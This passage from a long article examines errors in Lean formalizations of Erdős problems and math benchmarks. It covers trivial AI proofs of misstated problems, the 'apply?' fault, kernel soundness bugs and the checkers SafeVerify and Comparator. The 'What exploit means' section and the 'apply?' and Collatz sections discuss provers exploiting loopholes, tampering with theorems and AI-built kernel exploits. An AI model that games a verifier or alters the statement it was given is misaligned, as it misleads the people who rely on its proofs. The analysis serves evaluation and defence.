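Bloom answered about two hours later. He confirmed that Aristotle had correctly proved a problem that Erdős asked in at least one source, but said that it was the easier of two versions and that the proof did not appear to address the harder one. He compared its difficulty to that of competition problems. He also doubted that it meant much that the problem had been open for 30 years, since he knew of nobody who had seriously tried it and had himself just written it on the site and moved on. The problem's page now lists the two questions separately and credits Aristotle with solving the first.

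Later papers disagree about what went wrong. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the Lean statement initially had an unintended extra hypothesis, but that Aristotle's proof didn't use it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the case a misformalization. They say the Lean statement was weaker than Erdős intended, and that nobody noticed until Aristotle used the difference to give a trivial proof.

The extra hypothesis was a mistake in the Lean statement and weakened it, but the proof never used that hypothesis, so it also proves the theorem without it. The harder conditions are missing for a separate reason: the formalizer followed Erdős's own 1997 wording, which omits them. Comparing the Lean statement with that wording would have revealed only the extra hypothesis. *Formal Conjectures* therefore gives the better account of the formalization, though it leaves out that Erdős had also posed a harder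 version.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues state more firmly than the evidence allows that Erdős intended the harder version. Bloom thought that Erdős might have known the easy argument and miswritten the question in 1997, but he called this "pure speculation". He also pointed out that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its four authors had overlooked it. Erdős died in September 1996, so he can't clarify what he meant. The best-supported description is that Aristotle answered a question Erdős published, and that a harder and more interesting question with nearly the same wording remained open.

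People in the thread also disagreed about whether a short proof is itself a warning sign. Buzzard noted that Aristotle's proof was very short and that most interesting problems are unlikely to have such proofs. He cited a theorem of logic that some provable statements have only enormously long proofs. James Hanson objected that the theorem concerns artificial statements and cannot rule out even a three-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Hanson still thought it reasonable to guess that somebody had written Problem 124 down wrong. Both points are sound. A short proof is a good reason to reread the statement, but someone has to reread it to find out whether it is wrong.

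### Conditions missing from the source

The wording of Problem 728 was defective before anyone translated it into Lean. The problem is to determine how far a + b can exceed n when a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!. The first Lean version followed the source. For any positive ε and C, it required natural numbers a, b and n, with n positive, that satisfy the divisibility condition, with a and b each exceeding ε·n and their sum exceeding n + C·log n.

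Setting n = 1 answers this. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so C has no effect. If a is any whole number above ε and b = a + 1, the divisibility condition becomes the claim that a!·(a + 1)! divides (2a)!. This is true because the quotient is a Catalan number, which is always a whole number. Requiring n to be large doesn't make the problem much harder. If ε is below 1, setting a = b = n makes the two sides of the divisibility condition identical.

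After a discussion on the problem's page, the maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* restricted the question to small ε and added an upper bound, so that the condition on the sum became

n + C·log n < a + b < n + C'·log n.

For every C and every C' greater than C, there must now be solutions in which a + b exceeds n by more than C log n but less than C' log n. This rules out n = 1, where both bounds are 0. Setting a = b = n makes the excess equal to n, which still works for some constants (n = 36 does for C = 10 and C' = 11), but not for small ones, because n is always more than 2.7 times log n.

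Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, credits the solution to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, operated by Kevin Barreto, and calls it the first Erdős problem "regarded as fully resolved autonomously by an AI system". Here, "autonomously" refers to the proof. People had to work out what the question should be because the published wording had a two-line answer.

Whether Problem 918 poses a real question depends on whether it requires a chromatic number to be "equal to" or "at most" a given value. The chromatic number of a graph is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour. ℵ₀ is the size of the set of natural numbers, and ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ are the next two infinite sizes. The first draft in *Formal Conjectures* required a graph with ℵ₂ vertices and chromatic number ℵ₂ in which every subgraph on ℵ₁ vertices has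 chromatic number ℵ₀.

No such graph exists, for a trivial reason. A subgraph may omit edges, so one can take ℵ₁ vertices and no edges, and one colour is enough. Commenters on the website had noticed this. The Lean draft considered only induced subgraphs, which keep every edge between the chosen vertices, but AlphaProof found a trivial solution to that version as well. A short argument is to take any ℵ₁ vertices and suppose that ℵ₀ colours are enough for them. Since ℵ₁ is larger than ℵ₀, some colour covers ℵ₁ of the vertices. No edge joins two of these, so the subgraph they induce has chromatic number 1, not ℵ₀.

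A 1968 paper by Erdős and András Hajnal already had the correct wording, with "at most ℵ₀" and "induced", both of which are missing from a 1969 paper by Erdős. The maintainers changed "=" to "≤" in the Lean statement. The distinction between subgraphs and induced subgraphs then no longer matters, because removing edges cannot raise a graph's chromatic number.

The word "induced" is essential in Problem 128, which asks whether a graph with n vertices must contain a triangle if every induced subgraph on at least half of the vertices has more than n²/50 edges. Bloom's site originally had only "subgraph". No graph meets that condition, since deleting all the edges leaves a subgraph with none, so the answer is vacuously yes. Erdős had written "induced subgraph" in a 1993 paper, and "induced" was lost in copying. *Formal Conjectures* nevertheless files the case under implicit conventions rather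 than copying errors, on the grounds that readers would see that the problem is otherwise trivial.

It took several attempts at formalizing Problem 978 to find out which conditions the question needed. Let f be an irreducible polynomial of degree k with whole-number coefficients, meaning one that does not factor into polynomials of lower degree. The original question was whether infinitely many of the values f(n) are (k − 2)-power-free, that is, not divisible by the (k − 2)-th power of any prime. For k = 3 this would mean that f(n) has no prime factors, so the revised version requires k > 3. It also excludes degrees that are powers of two and requires that there be no prime whose (k − 2)-th power divides f(n) for every n.

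The last condition is easy to miss, because the polynomials that violate it look ordinary. An example is

f(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4) + 8.

This polynomial is irreducible of degree k = 5, which is not a power of two. The product of five consecutive whole numbers is always divisible by 120 and therefore by 8, so every value of f is divisible by 2³, which is 2^(k − 2). Without a condition that excludes such polynomials, a prover could refute the question with this single example and not address the intended problem. *Formal Conjectures* describes the episode as a benefit to the informal literature, since the website now states the question with its conditions.

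An unexpected disproof can also mean that the source was mistaken about the mathematics. Problem 730 asks whether there are infinitely many pairs of different numbers n and m for which the binomial coefficients "2n choose n" and "2m choose m" have the same prime factors. The numbers 87 and 88 form such a pair. AlphaProof disproved an accurately formalized remark attached to the problem by finding that the binomial coefficients for n = 10,003, 10,004 and 10,005 all have the same prime factors. This can be checked by hand because a prime p divides "2n choose n" exactly when some digit of n in base p is greater than (p − 1)/2.

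### Slips made in translation

In Problem 480 the informal statement was fine. It says that for any infinite sequence x₁, x₂, … of numbers between 0 and 1 there are infinitely many pairs m, n with

|x_{m+n} − x_m| ≤ 1/(√5 · n).

Fan Chung and Ronald Graham had already proved this on paper. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the Lean version required m ≠ 0 where it should have required n ≠ 0. When n = 0, the left side is |x_m − x_m|, which is 0, and the right side is 1/0, which Lean also evaluates as 0. The inequality therefore holds for every m, which is enough to give infinitely many pairs. If the same mistake were made in a companion claim that such differences must exceed some bound, n = 0 would be a counterexample.

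The mathematician John Baez came across the case while correcting a post about which AI company had first solved Erdős problems. On its news page, Harmonic claimed solutions to "multiple open Erdos problems". Baez counted three and noted that for the third, Problem 480, Aristotle had found a trivial proof by exploiting an error in the formalization. A kernel-checked proof that established nothing about sequences had been counted among the company's achievements, at least in Baez's reconstruction of the list.

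A faulty statement can even lead to the right verdict, as happened with Problem 56. Let A be a set of numbers from 1 to N in which no k + 1 members are pairwise coprime (two numbers are coprime if they have no common factor above 1). One such set consists of all the multiples of the first k primes up to N, and Erdős asked whether it is always the largest. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention this problem as one where AI exposed a missing hypothesis, but they don't specify the hypothesis. The question certainly needs N to be at least as large as the k-th prime. Otherwise, N = 2 and k = 2 give a counterexample, because the set {1, 2} qualifies by having only two members, while the multiples of 2 and 3 up to 2 form the smaller set {2}.

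The answer to the properly stated question is also no. Rudolf Ahlswede and Levon Khachatrian found a counterexample for k = 212 in 1994, and it is far from obvious. A prover that answered "false" because of N = 2 would therefore agree with the literature, and an evaluation that compared only the verdicts would count its answer as a success.

### What AlphaProof Nexus settled

The cases described so far were found one at a time, but Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran a prover on a whole collection of problems. Their system, AlphaProof Nexus, uses the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to draft a Lean proof with gaps and revise it in response to Lean's error messages. It can pass small gaps to AlphaProof. A second model ranks the unfinished drafts, and the system continues mostly from the promising ones.

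| Source of the statements | Attempted | Settled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Erdős problems | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Conjectures from the OEIS | 492 | 44 | 8.9% |

The OEIS (On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences) is a catalogue whose entries often include observed but unproved patterns. Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost at a few hundred dollars per Erdős problem. A simpler agent, which alternates between the language model and Lean, later solved the same nine problems but cost more on the hardest ones. AlphaProof on its own solved none of them. The simpler agent had an advantage because the researchers tried it only on problems they already knew to be within reach.

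The wording of two of the Erdős problems changed after the system had settled them. Problem 125, a relative of Problem 124, is to determine whether the numbers formed by adding a sum of distinct powers of 3 to a sum of distinct powers of 4 have positive density. The first part of Problem 741 concerns a set A for which the sums of two members have positive density. The question is whether A can always be split into two parts that each have this property. In both proofs, "density" meant natural density.

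The natural density of a set is the limit, as N grows, of the share of the numbers up to N that belong to it. This limit does not always exist. For example, the numbers whose first decimal digit is 1 make up one ninth of the numbers up to 999 but more than half of the numbers up to 1,999, and the share keeps swinging between these levels. The set therefore has no natural density, although it is not sparse. Such a set still has an upper density and a lower density, which are the highest and lowest levels that the share keeps returning to. Whether a set has positive density can depend on which of the three notions is used. A formalizer has to choose one, and the choice may make the problem much easier to prove. These two results are correct under natural density, and the revised wording makes clear what they leave open.

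Problem 57 on Ben Green's list of open problems is to determine whether two spaces of functions with a certain quadratic structure are the same. The functions assign complex numbers to the elements of an abelian group, which is a group where the order in which two elements are combined doesn't matter. AlphaProof Nexus first solved a variant for real-valued functions. Green then told the researchers that he had meant the complex case.

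The system could not settle the complex case directly. A numerical search suggested a counterexample on the three-element group ℤ/3ℤ, but this was only a candidate because the search used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds its results. The researchers wrote a Lean statement asserting that the candidate refutes the intended conjecture, and AlphaProof Nexus proved it. This answered Green's question, but only because the researchers could ask him what he meant.

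Some quantum optics problems, by contrast, specify the number system. They ask whether certain graphs, which describe states of several entangled particles, exist with edge weights that are real, complex, or limited to −1, 0 and 1. When the statement names the choice of weights, a result for one choice is hard to mistake for a result about another.

The headline figures count settled statements and don't measure how much a result matters. Even a faithful statement may turn out to have been solved already, which was Buzzard's second worry about Problem 124. *Formal Conjectures* picked 100 open statements at random as a fixed test set and has since reclassified 17 of them as solved. For 3 of the 17, the maintainers found the answer already in the literature.

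### What "exploit" means

Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that Aristotle exploited a weak formulation of Problem 124, and Baez uses the same verb for Problem 480. The evidence from these cases doesn't support the implication that a prover knew what people wanted and looked for a way around it.

If n = 0 or n = 1 is enough to prove a Lean statement, a prover may well find that proof early, just as a mathematician would try small cases first. The proof is valid, and it is what the operator asked for. A prover that works only from the formal text has no basis for avoiding a solution such as n = 1 in Problem 728, because nothing in the text marks it as unwanted. The mistake is in the statement, and whoever wrote or copied it is responsible.

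It would be different if a prover altered the task by editing the theorem, adding an axiom that supplies the conclusion, or redefining a symbol so that the same text means something easier. Tsoukalas and colleagues guard against this by letting their agents edit only marked parts of the file. After each round of edits, a program checks that the target theorem is unchanged. A separate tool, SafeVerify, compares the finished proof with the original specification and looks for forbidden axioms. These checks would stop a system from tampering with Problem 480, but they would accept the n = 0 proof because it doesn't change the theorem.

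The distinction is harder to draw when an AI system writes the statement as well as the proof. Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving* quotes an account of Problem 367 in which Google's Gemini Deep Think proved a needed identity in about ten minutes and a mathematician spent half an hour making the proof more elementary. Alexeev then used Aristotle to turn the argument into Lean, which took two to three hours. He wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits". Had Aristotle written it, there would have been no original statement to tamper with, and Aristotle could have drifted towards an easier one without breaking any rule.

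Showing that a system deliberately exploited a misformalized statement would require evidence of how it reached its proof. *Formal Conjectures* prints the informal problem as a comment above each theorem, so a language model that reads the whole file can compare the two. If its working notes showed that it noticed a mismatch, used it and did not disclose it, the charge would be fair. The accounts of Problems 124, 480 and 918 describe the finished proofs but cite no such notes, so they are equally consistent with a system that never compared the Lean statement with the informal problem.

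Taking the easier option is also unobjectionable if the person who posed the problem offered it. The official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem lists four alternatives, and proving any one of them counts as a solution. Two of these, C and D, allow an outside force to act on the fluid. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the proof that OpenAI announced in 2026 establishes both. It shows that a smooth flow can break down in finite time under a suitable force, which is a weaker claim than a breakdown with no force. Some mathematicians may have hoped for the stronger result, but the official statement explicitly allows the weaker one, whereas Erdős left no such statement for Problem 124.

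## Failures that leave the statement correct

A machine proof can also fail even when its formal statement is faithful. The checking software may accept a file that contains no valid proof, or the published paper may describe a different argument from the one the kernel checked. Correcting the statement would fix neither failure, though people often discuss both together with misformalization.

### The "apply?" fault

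The Chinese company DeepSeek released the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in 2025. Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI, suspected that some of the examples were misformalized (InfoQ, 2025). He also pointed to talk among Lean users that the prover's proofs for PutnamBench, a set of problems from a university competition, contained a hidden "sorry". At least some of them did, and Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced the problem to a tactic called "apply?".

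The "apply?" tactic searches the library for theorems that might help with an unfinished proof and prints suggestions. If none of them completes the proof, it fills the gap with a "sorry", and Lean normally warns the user. Lean also inserts its own placeholders after reporting an error, so that it can continue through the file, and it hides later error messages that involve those placeholders. In Lean 4.9, the version DeepSeek used, "apply?" labelled its "sorry" as one of these error placeholders even though it had reported no error.

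The affected proofs combined "apply?" with a particular mistake about Lean's hierarchy of types. The mistake made Lean abandon the theorem before warning about the "sorry" placeholder or passing anything to the kernel. Lean should then have reported the mistake, but it hid the error because of the placeholder. The user saw no error or warning, even for a "proof" of False.

The kernel never accepted a bad proof. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, showed in the same discussion that Lean had not stored the theorem and that any later attempt to use it failed. DeepSeek had apparently checked its proofs only with a program that passes files to Lean and returns the messages, so a proof with no reported errors counted as a success.

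Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, counted three affected proofs: one for MiniF2F, a benchmark of mostly school-level competition problems, and two for PutnamBench. He expected DeepSeek's MiniF2F score to drop by only one problem. The effect on PutnamBench was harder to estimate because DeepSeek had not yet published its solutions and had described the suspicious combination as common in the smaller version of its model. Another participant in the thread remarked that any prover trained by reinforcement learning will use such a loophole once it finds one.

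The simple check "#print axioms" would have exposed the fault with an error saying that the theorem did not exist. Rob Lewis's program for grading students' Lean homework did report the theorem as missing. The tool lean4checker, which rechecks stored proofs with the kernel, found nothing wrong because there was no stored proof to check. A change in Lean 4.13 had already removed the original fault. Zhu later found a variant in the then-current version, which the developers fixed for Lean 4.20.

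Rute treated the misformalized problems as a separate matter. One proof in DeepSeek's paper was of a misformalized MiniF2F theorem, and some ProverBench problems were false or vacuously true. Stricter proof checking would not have caught these errors. *ProofGate*, an audit of proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and two other provers, argues that published scores conflate these kinds of failure and tests for each separately.

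### The Collatz "disproof"

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that the kernel wrongly accepted. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The proof contained no "sorry", but it relied on a kernel bug and so was no evidence against the conjecture. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour. This account comes from de Moura's postmortem, as quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* on the discussion site Tildes.

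The bug concerned inductive types, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their elements. For instance, a natural number is either 0 or the successor of another natural number. In a nested inductive type, the new type appears inside an existing one, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles such a definition by generating a simpler auxiliary type. If the existing type had a parameter that wasn't used to build its elements, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for it. A user could put an invalid expression there and derive a contradiction.

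Ordinary Lean text could not trigger the bug, because the part of Lean that processes such text rejects the invalid expression. An exploit had to use a program that sends the definition directly to the kernel. De Moura therefore described the bug as a programming error rather than a flaw in Lean's logic.

Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written kernel. That version did check the expression that Lean's kernel overlooked, but it had an unrelated bug in how it checked expressions that extract a component from a structured object. A single expression in the file exploited both bugs. Nanoda's developer had fixed its bug shortly before. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the bug report.

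De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works if users keep both programs up to date, since it took two distinct bugs for both to accept a false proof. Lean (2026) similarly argues in slides that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs neither would catch alone. This depends on the kernels disagreeing, but according to Lean's release notes for version 4.33.1, nanoda also accepted the false proof that resulted from a bug fixed in August. The notes mention no second bug, so the two kernels apparently had the same flaw.

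Because of that mistake, Lean's kernel sometimes failed to recognise that an expression was a proposition and skipped the check that stops users from extracting data from a proof. Lean needs this check because it treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. Without it, someone could prove "there is a natural number" once with 0 and once with 1, extract the number from each proof and conclude that 0 = 1.

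Lean's developers believed that another kernel, lean4lean, did not have this bug. But lean4lean did have the Collatz bug, because its code for inductive types was adapted from the official kernel. The protection a second kernel provides therefore depends on the bug and on how independently its programmers worked.

AI systems are now helping to find such bugs. Lean's notes for version 4.32.1 credit Patrick Hulin, working with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, with a bug fixed on 22 July, a week before the Collatz one. In August Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find another bug, and an OpenAI agent built two exploits for it, both of which Nanoda rejected. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 list five soundness bugs (ones that could let the kernel accept a false theorem), including Hulin's and the Collatz one. Two of the five could also mislead users of Comparator.

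### What Comparator and SafeVerify cover

*SafeVerify* takes two compiled Lean files, a target with "sorry" in place of the proofs and a submission that should fill them in. It rechecks the contents of both files with Lean's kernel. It then checks that every theorem in the target appears in the submission with the same name and statement, and rejects any axiom other than the three standard ones. Its maintainers provide a special version for DeepSeek-Prover-V2's MiniF2F proofs.

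*Comparator*, which the Lean FRO developed for AI competitions, makes a similar comparison, but its sealed environment also stops hidden code from tampering with the rest of the computer. It can run nanoda alongside Lean's own kernel.

| Problem | SafeVerify | Comparator with Lean's kernel only | Comparator with nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|
| The theorem is missing, as in the "apply?" cases | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
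| The submission changes the statement or adds an axiom | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| The submission runs harmful code while Lean compiles it | Offers no protection | Contains it | Contains it |
| The Collatz bug, before the fix | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if nanoda is up to date |
| The August bug that nanoda also had, before the fix | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| The trusted statement is misformalized | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

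The Lean Language Reference advises treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. For high-risk cases, it recommends Comparator with external checkers enabled. The sample configuration in Comparator's documentation leaves the external checker nanoda off, so anyone who copies it relies on Lean's kernel alone. Compiling a suspect submission before running Comparator is unsafe because the submission could alter the trusted statement.

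Both tools are less reliable when a problem leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. Comparator cannot distinguish a real answer from one that restates the question, and its documentation requires an additional verifier, possibly a person, for every such solution. If a finished definition in the target uses an unfinished one, SafeVerify allows the submission to change both, so a solver could change what the theorem means without changing its text.

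### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result as a written proof with a Lean formalization. The formal statement, taken almost unchanged from *Formal Conjectures*, covers C and D, the two of the four official alternatives that allow an outside force. According to the description of *NavierStokesAndEuler*, OpenAI's repository for the Lean code, in both cases there are, for every positive viscosity, smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution lasts for all time. C is the version for flow in unbounded space and is limited to solutions with bounded energy, while D is the version for periodic flow.

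The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questions the strength of the result because it depends on a force and because OpenAI does not intend to claim the million-dollar prize. Neither point makes the formal statement unfaithful.

The dispute is about the written proof. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, October 2026) compares parts of OpenAI's paper with the Lean code and finds that some lemmas and arguments differ. The study argues that the Lean code does not show OpenAI's paper to be correct, but does not claim that it is wrong.

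Such differences are to be expected from the way AI systems formalize proofs. The system starts with a faithful formal statement and a written proof, then revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it. The accepted proof does not have to follow the written one, and if the written proof contains an error, the system has to depart from it to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to formalize a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof relied on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. The model replaced it with the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. The theorem is true and Lean confirmed it, but the original proof is still wrong.

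#### Four derivatives or five

Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper is about solving Nφ = F for φ. F is a smooth function of two periodic variables with average 0, and N takes the derivative in a fixed direction. The lemma bounds φ and its derivatives up to order m by those of F up to order m + 4. The bound in the closest Lean theorem uses derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

The extra derivative comes from a slightly different calculation. F is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k given by a pair of whole numbers, and the paper's argument bounds the size of each wave.

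1. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its wave at frequency k has size at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^(−m−4).
2. Undoing the derivative can multiply this by as much as a constant times 1 + |k|.
3. Taking m derivatives of the result can multiply it by a constant times |k|^m.

The result is at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^(−3), which has a finite sum over all pairs k. The Lean proof uses a sum with exponent −4 instead, so it needs one more derivative of F.

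The paper's bound is stronger because it requires less of F. The calculation suggests that this bound is correct, but the Lean theorem does not prove it. The difference hardly matters for the final result. F has derivatives of every order, so both bounds apply to it, and the weaker one was enough for the Lean proof. But a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 elsewhere cannot cite the Lean code as confirmation.

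#### The pressure-flux bound

OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs a particular flow whose velocity becomes unbounded. To conclude that no smooth solution lasts for all time, one also has to rule out a different, better-behaved solution with the same force and starting conditions. Lemma 10.5 does this by showing that two such solutions must have the same velocity.

Its proof subtracts one solution from the other and studies the differences in velocity and pressure inside a ball of radius R, which it lets grow. The pressure flux measures how much the pressure difference contributes near the edge of the ball, and the proof needs an upper bound on it. Let B measure the size of the velocity difference in the ball and A how steeply that difference changes from place to place. With C standing for a constant that does not depend on R, the two bounds are:

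- in the paper, (C/R) · [(B + 1) · B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) · B^(3/4)]
- in Lean, C · [(B^(1/2) + 1) · (A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) · B^(3/4)]

The last terms agree once the paper's factor 1/R is multiplied in, but only the Lean bound contains A. The paper bounds B in terms of A, but it has no inequality in the other direction that would remove A from the Lean bound, so the paper's bound does not follow from the Lean one.

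The bounds differ because the proofs do. The paper cites a published theorem about Riesz transforms, the operators it uses to express pressure in terms of velocity. The Lean proof uses only an easier case of that theorem, but applying that case requires a derivative of the velocity difference, which introduces A. The Lean version is stronger in one respect, because it covers every moment in the time interval, while the paper's covers almost every moment.

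#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. This fits what Bastounis and colleagues found, and OpenAI thereby concedes their main point. If there are two proofs, Lean has checked one of them, and the paper that mathematicians are trying to understand presents the other. Hansen told the newspaper he thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution of the problem.

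Bastounis and colleagues want the written proof to go through ordinary peer review. They also expect substantial mismatches in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, but their examination of it is only preliminary.

When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the two passages, it described each discrepancy in a little over three minutes. They had told the model that they suspected a mistranslation, so this does not show how well it would do without a hint. The researchers still had to compare the paper and the code by hand, which they call "delicate and highly time consuming". Translating the Lean proof back into English would not avoid this work, because someone would have to check that translation too. The researchers also prove that faithful translation is in general harder than the halting problem.

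The table compares misformalization with the two failures that leave the statement correct.

| Failure | What is wrong | What a passed check still proves | Who can detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misformalization | The formal statement does not capture the intended question | The formal statement is true | Someone who understands the intended question and reads the statement and its definitions |
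| Accepted file without a valid proof | The checker has a bug, or the evaluation program misreads its output | Nothing about the theorem | Anyone who runs the file through a checker without the fault, even without understanding the mathematics |
| Mismatch between paper and Lean proof | The paper's lemmas or arguments are not the ones the kernel checked | The final theorem is true, but the paper's proof may contain errors | A specialist who compares the paper with the code, possibly with an AI system's help |

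## Where errors enter, how common they are and what they do to scores

*Formal Conjectures* divides misformalizations into three levels, because some need a correction in the Lean text and others in the informal problem behind it. At the translation level, the informal statement is accurate and explicit, but the formalizer translated it incorrectly. At the underspecified level, the informal statement is accurate but omits something that readers in the field would supply. At the source level, the informal statement differs from what its author meant. A Lean expert who doesn't know the subject can usually fix a translation-level error but may not notice a source-level one.

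### Six types of error

The three levels contain six types. The table shows how the 291 misformalizations that the maintainers have fixed are spread among them.

| Level | Type | What went wrong | Fixed cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | Lean reads the text differently from how the formalizer expected | 9 | 3.1% |
| Translation | Semantic | The formalizer overlooked how Lean represents a type or an operation | 103 | 35.4% |
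| Translation | Misrepresentation | The formalizer used a wrong quantifier or connective, or dropped a stated hypothesis | 140 | 48.1% |
| Underspecified | Implicit convention | The source relies on a condition that experts take for granted | 23 | 7.9% |
| Source | Reporting | The statement changed as people repeated it | 15 | 5.2% |
| Source | Mathematical | The source contains a mathematical error or is clearly not as intended | 1 | 0.3% |

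Erdős Problem 1054 had a syntactic error. List the divisors of a whole number m from the smallest up and add them one at a time. If one of the running totals is n, then m is a candidate, and f(n) is the least candidate. For example, f(7) = 4, because 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. The question is whether the limit superior of f(n)/n is infinite, or in other words whether this ratio exceeds every bound. Here is the central expression before and after the correction:

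```
atTop.limsup (fun n => (f n : EReal) / n = ⊤)
atTop.limsup (fun n => (f n : EReal) / n) = ⊤
```

The symbol ⊤ means infinity, and EReal is the real numbers with plus and minus infinity added. The second line takes the limit superior of the ratios and compares it with infinity. In the first line the bracket closes too late, so Lean compares each ratio with infinity separately and takes the limit superior of the resulting propositions. Lean accepts this because it ranks False below True. The resulting statement means "f(n)/n is infinite for infinitely many n". The ratio of two whole numbers is never infinite, so the answer to the faulty question is no, regardless of the divisors.

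Semantic errors include most of the slips with default values and the number 0. Another example is Problem 274, which asks whether a group can split into several cosets (shifted copies of subgroups) of different sizes. The first Lean version used Mathlib's general notion of a partition. For subgroups, this notion only requires the parts to generate the group together, not to cover it. The multiples of 2 and the multiples of 3 generate all the integers, since 3 − 2 = 1, but neither set contains 1.

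Misrepresentation is the largest group of errors, and it doesn't depend on any quirk of Lean. Problem 944 asks whether graphs with certain properties exist. The formalizer fixed the set of vertices before asking for the graph, so the answer could be "yes" only if every set of vertices, however small, had a suitable graph.

The statement of Problem 58, the question from Ben Green's list about sums of two sets, left out the restriction to large N, which is an implicit convention. The maintainers added it with Lean's quantifier for "for all sufficiently large N". Problem 918 had a reporting error, in which "at most ℵ₀" had become "ℵ₀". Problem 728 had the only mathematical error.

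Translation errors account for 252 of the 291 cases (87%), although in most of the well-known Erdős cases the source itself was incomplete or wrong. The 291 cases include only errors that somebody noticed. Comparing a Lean statement with its informal version reveals translation errors but not source errors, because both texts contain the same mistake. Source errors therefore probably make up more than 5% of the errors that nobody has noticed yet.

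The classification also involves judgment, as with the missing "induced" in Problem 128, whose Lean statement contained a misrepresentation error as well. The six types do not cover errors caused by changes to Mathlib. When its developers revise a definition, a statement that was faithful when written can change meaning without any edit to its text.

### What automatic checkers count

The 291 corrections do not give an error rate either, since nobody knows how many errors are left. Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched much more widely in an audit they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It covered FormalMath, CombiBench, ProverBench, miniF2F and ProofNet, a set of 371 undergraduate exercises. Several of these benchmarks exist in more than one edition, so the audit covered 13 variants with 10,318 statements in all.

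The tools are Lean programs, most of which look for operations that may return a default value. For a/b, for example, a program tries to prove from the surrounding hypotheses that b is not 0, and reports a finding if it fails. Others run similar checks on natural-number subtraction, square roots and logarithms. A stricter group searches for outright defects: small concrete values that refute the theorem, hypotheses that imply False, and axioms declared in the problem file.

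The programs produced 4,833 findings. Ammanamanchi and colleagues class 398 of these as mechanically certified. (Their text once says 399, but the rows of their table add up to 398.)

Not all of the 398 are misformalizations. Half of them, 199, appear to be axiom declarations in ProverBench. Such an axiom invalidates the test, but the theorem may still be faithful to the informal statement. Another 79 are counterexamples, and most of the rest are presumably vacuous theorems.

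Dividing the audit's 4,833 findings by its 10,318 statements gives 47%, which is not a meaningful error rate because some statements are counted more than once and some have several findings. Two of the audit's seven editions of miniF2F contain the same formal statements and differ only in how they divide them into practice and test problems. FormalMath appears both in full and as a selection of 425 problems. ProverBench has 370 findings for 325 problems because a single statement can trigger several checkers.

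A finding also shows only that a program failed to prove a condition, which may still hold because of a definition or type that the program does not take into account. The researchers labelled 55 of the ProverBench warnings by hand and found 13 false alarms. A missing condition may also be harmless, like the redundant one in the 1962 IMO problem with nested square roots.

The count is also too low because these programs never read the informal problem, so they cannot detect when a translator omitted half of the question or chose the wrong concept. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (*Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, 2024) examined the published Lean 4 versions of ProofNet by hand and found mistakes in 118 of the 371 statements (31.8%). These versions were nearly direct conversions from the earlier Lean 3. The automatic checkers certified only 5 issues in one of these versions.

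The checkers' findings fell only from 82 to 67 in ProofNet#, the corrected edition that Poiroux and colleagues released, although a sharp drop would be expected if findings measured errors. Most findings evidently concern harmless expressions, and the checkers miss most of the mistakes that people found. The checkers are still useful because they take little effort to run and a counterexample is conclusive, but their totals cannot be used to compare the quality of benchmarks.

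### What people find

Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared all 488 miniF2F problems with their Lean versions. About 40% of the Lean statements contained an error, and more than half differed in some way from the informal versions. The researchers changed over 300 Lean statements.

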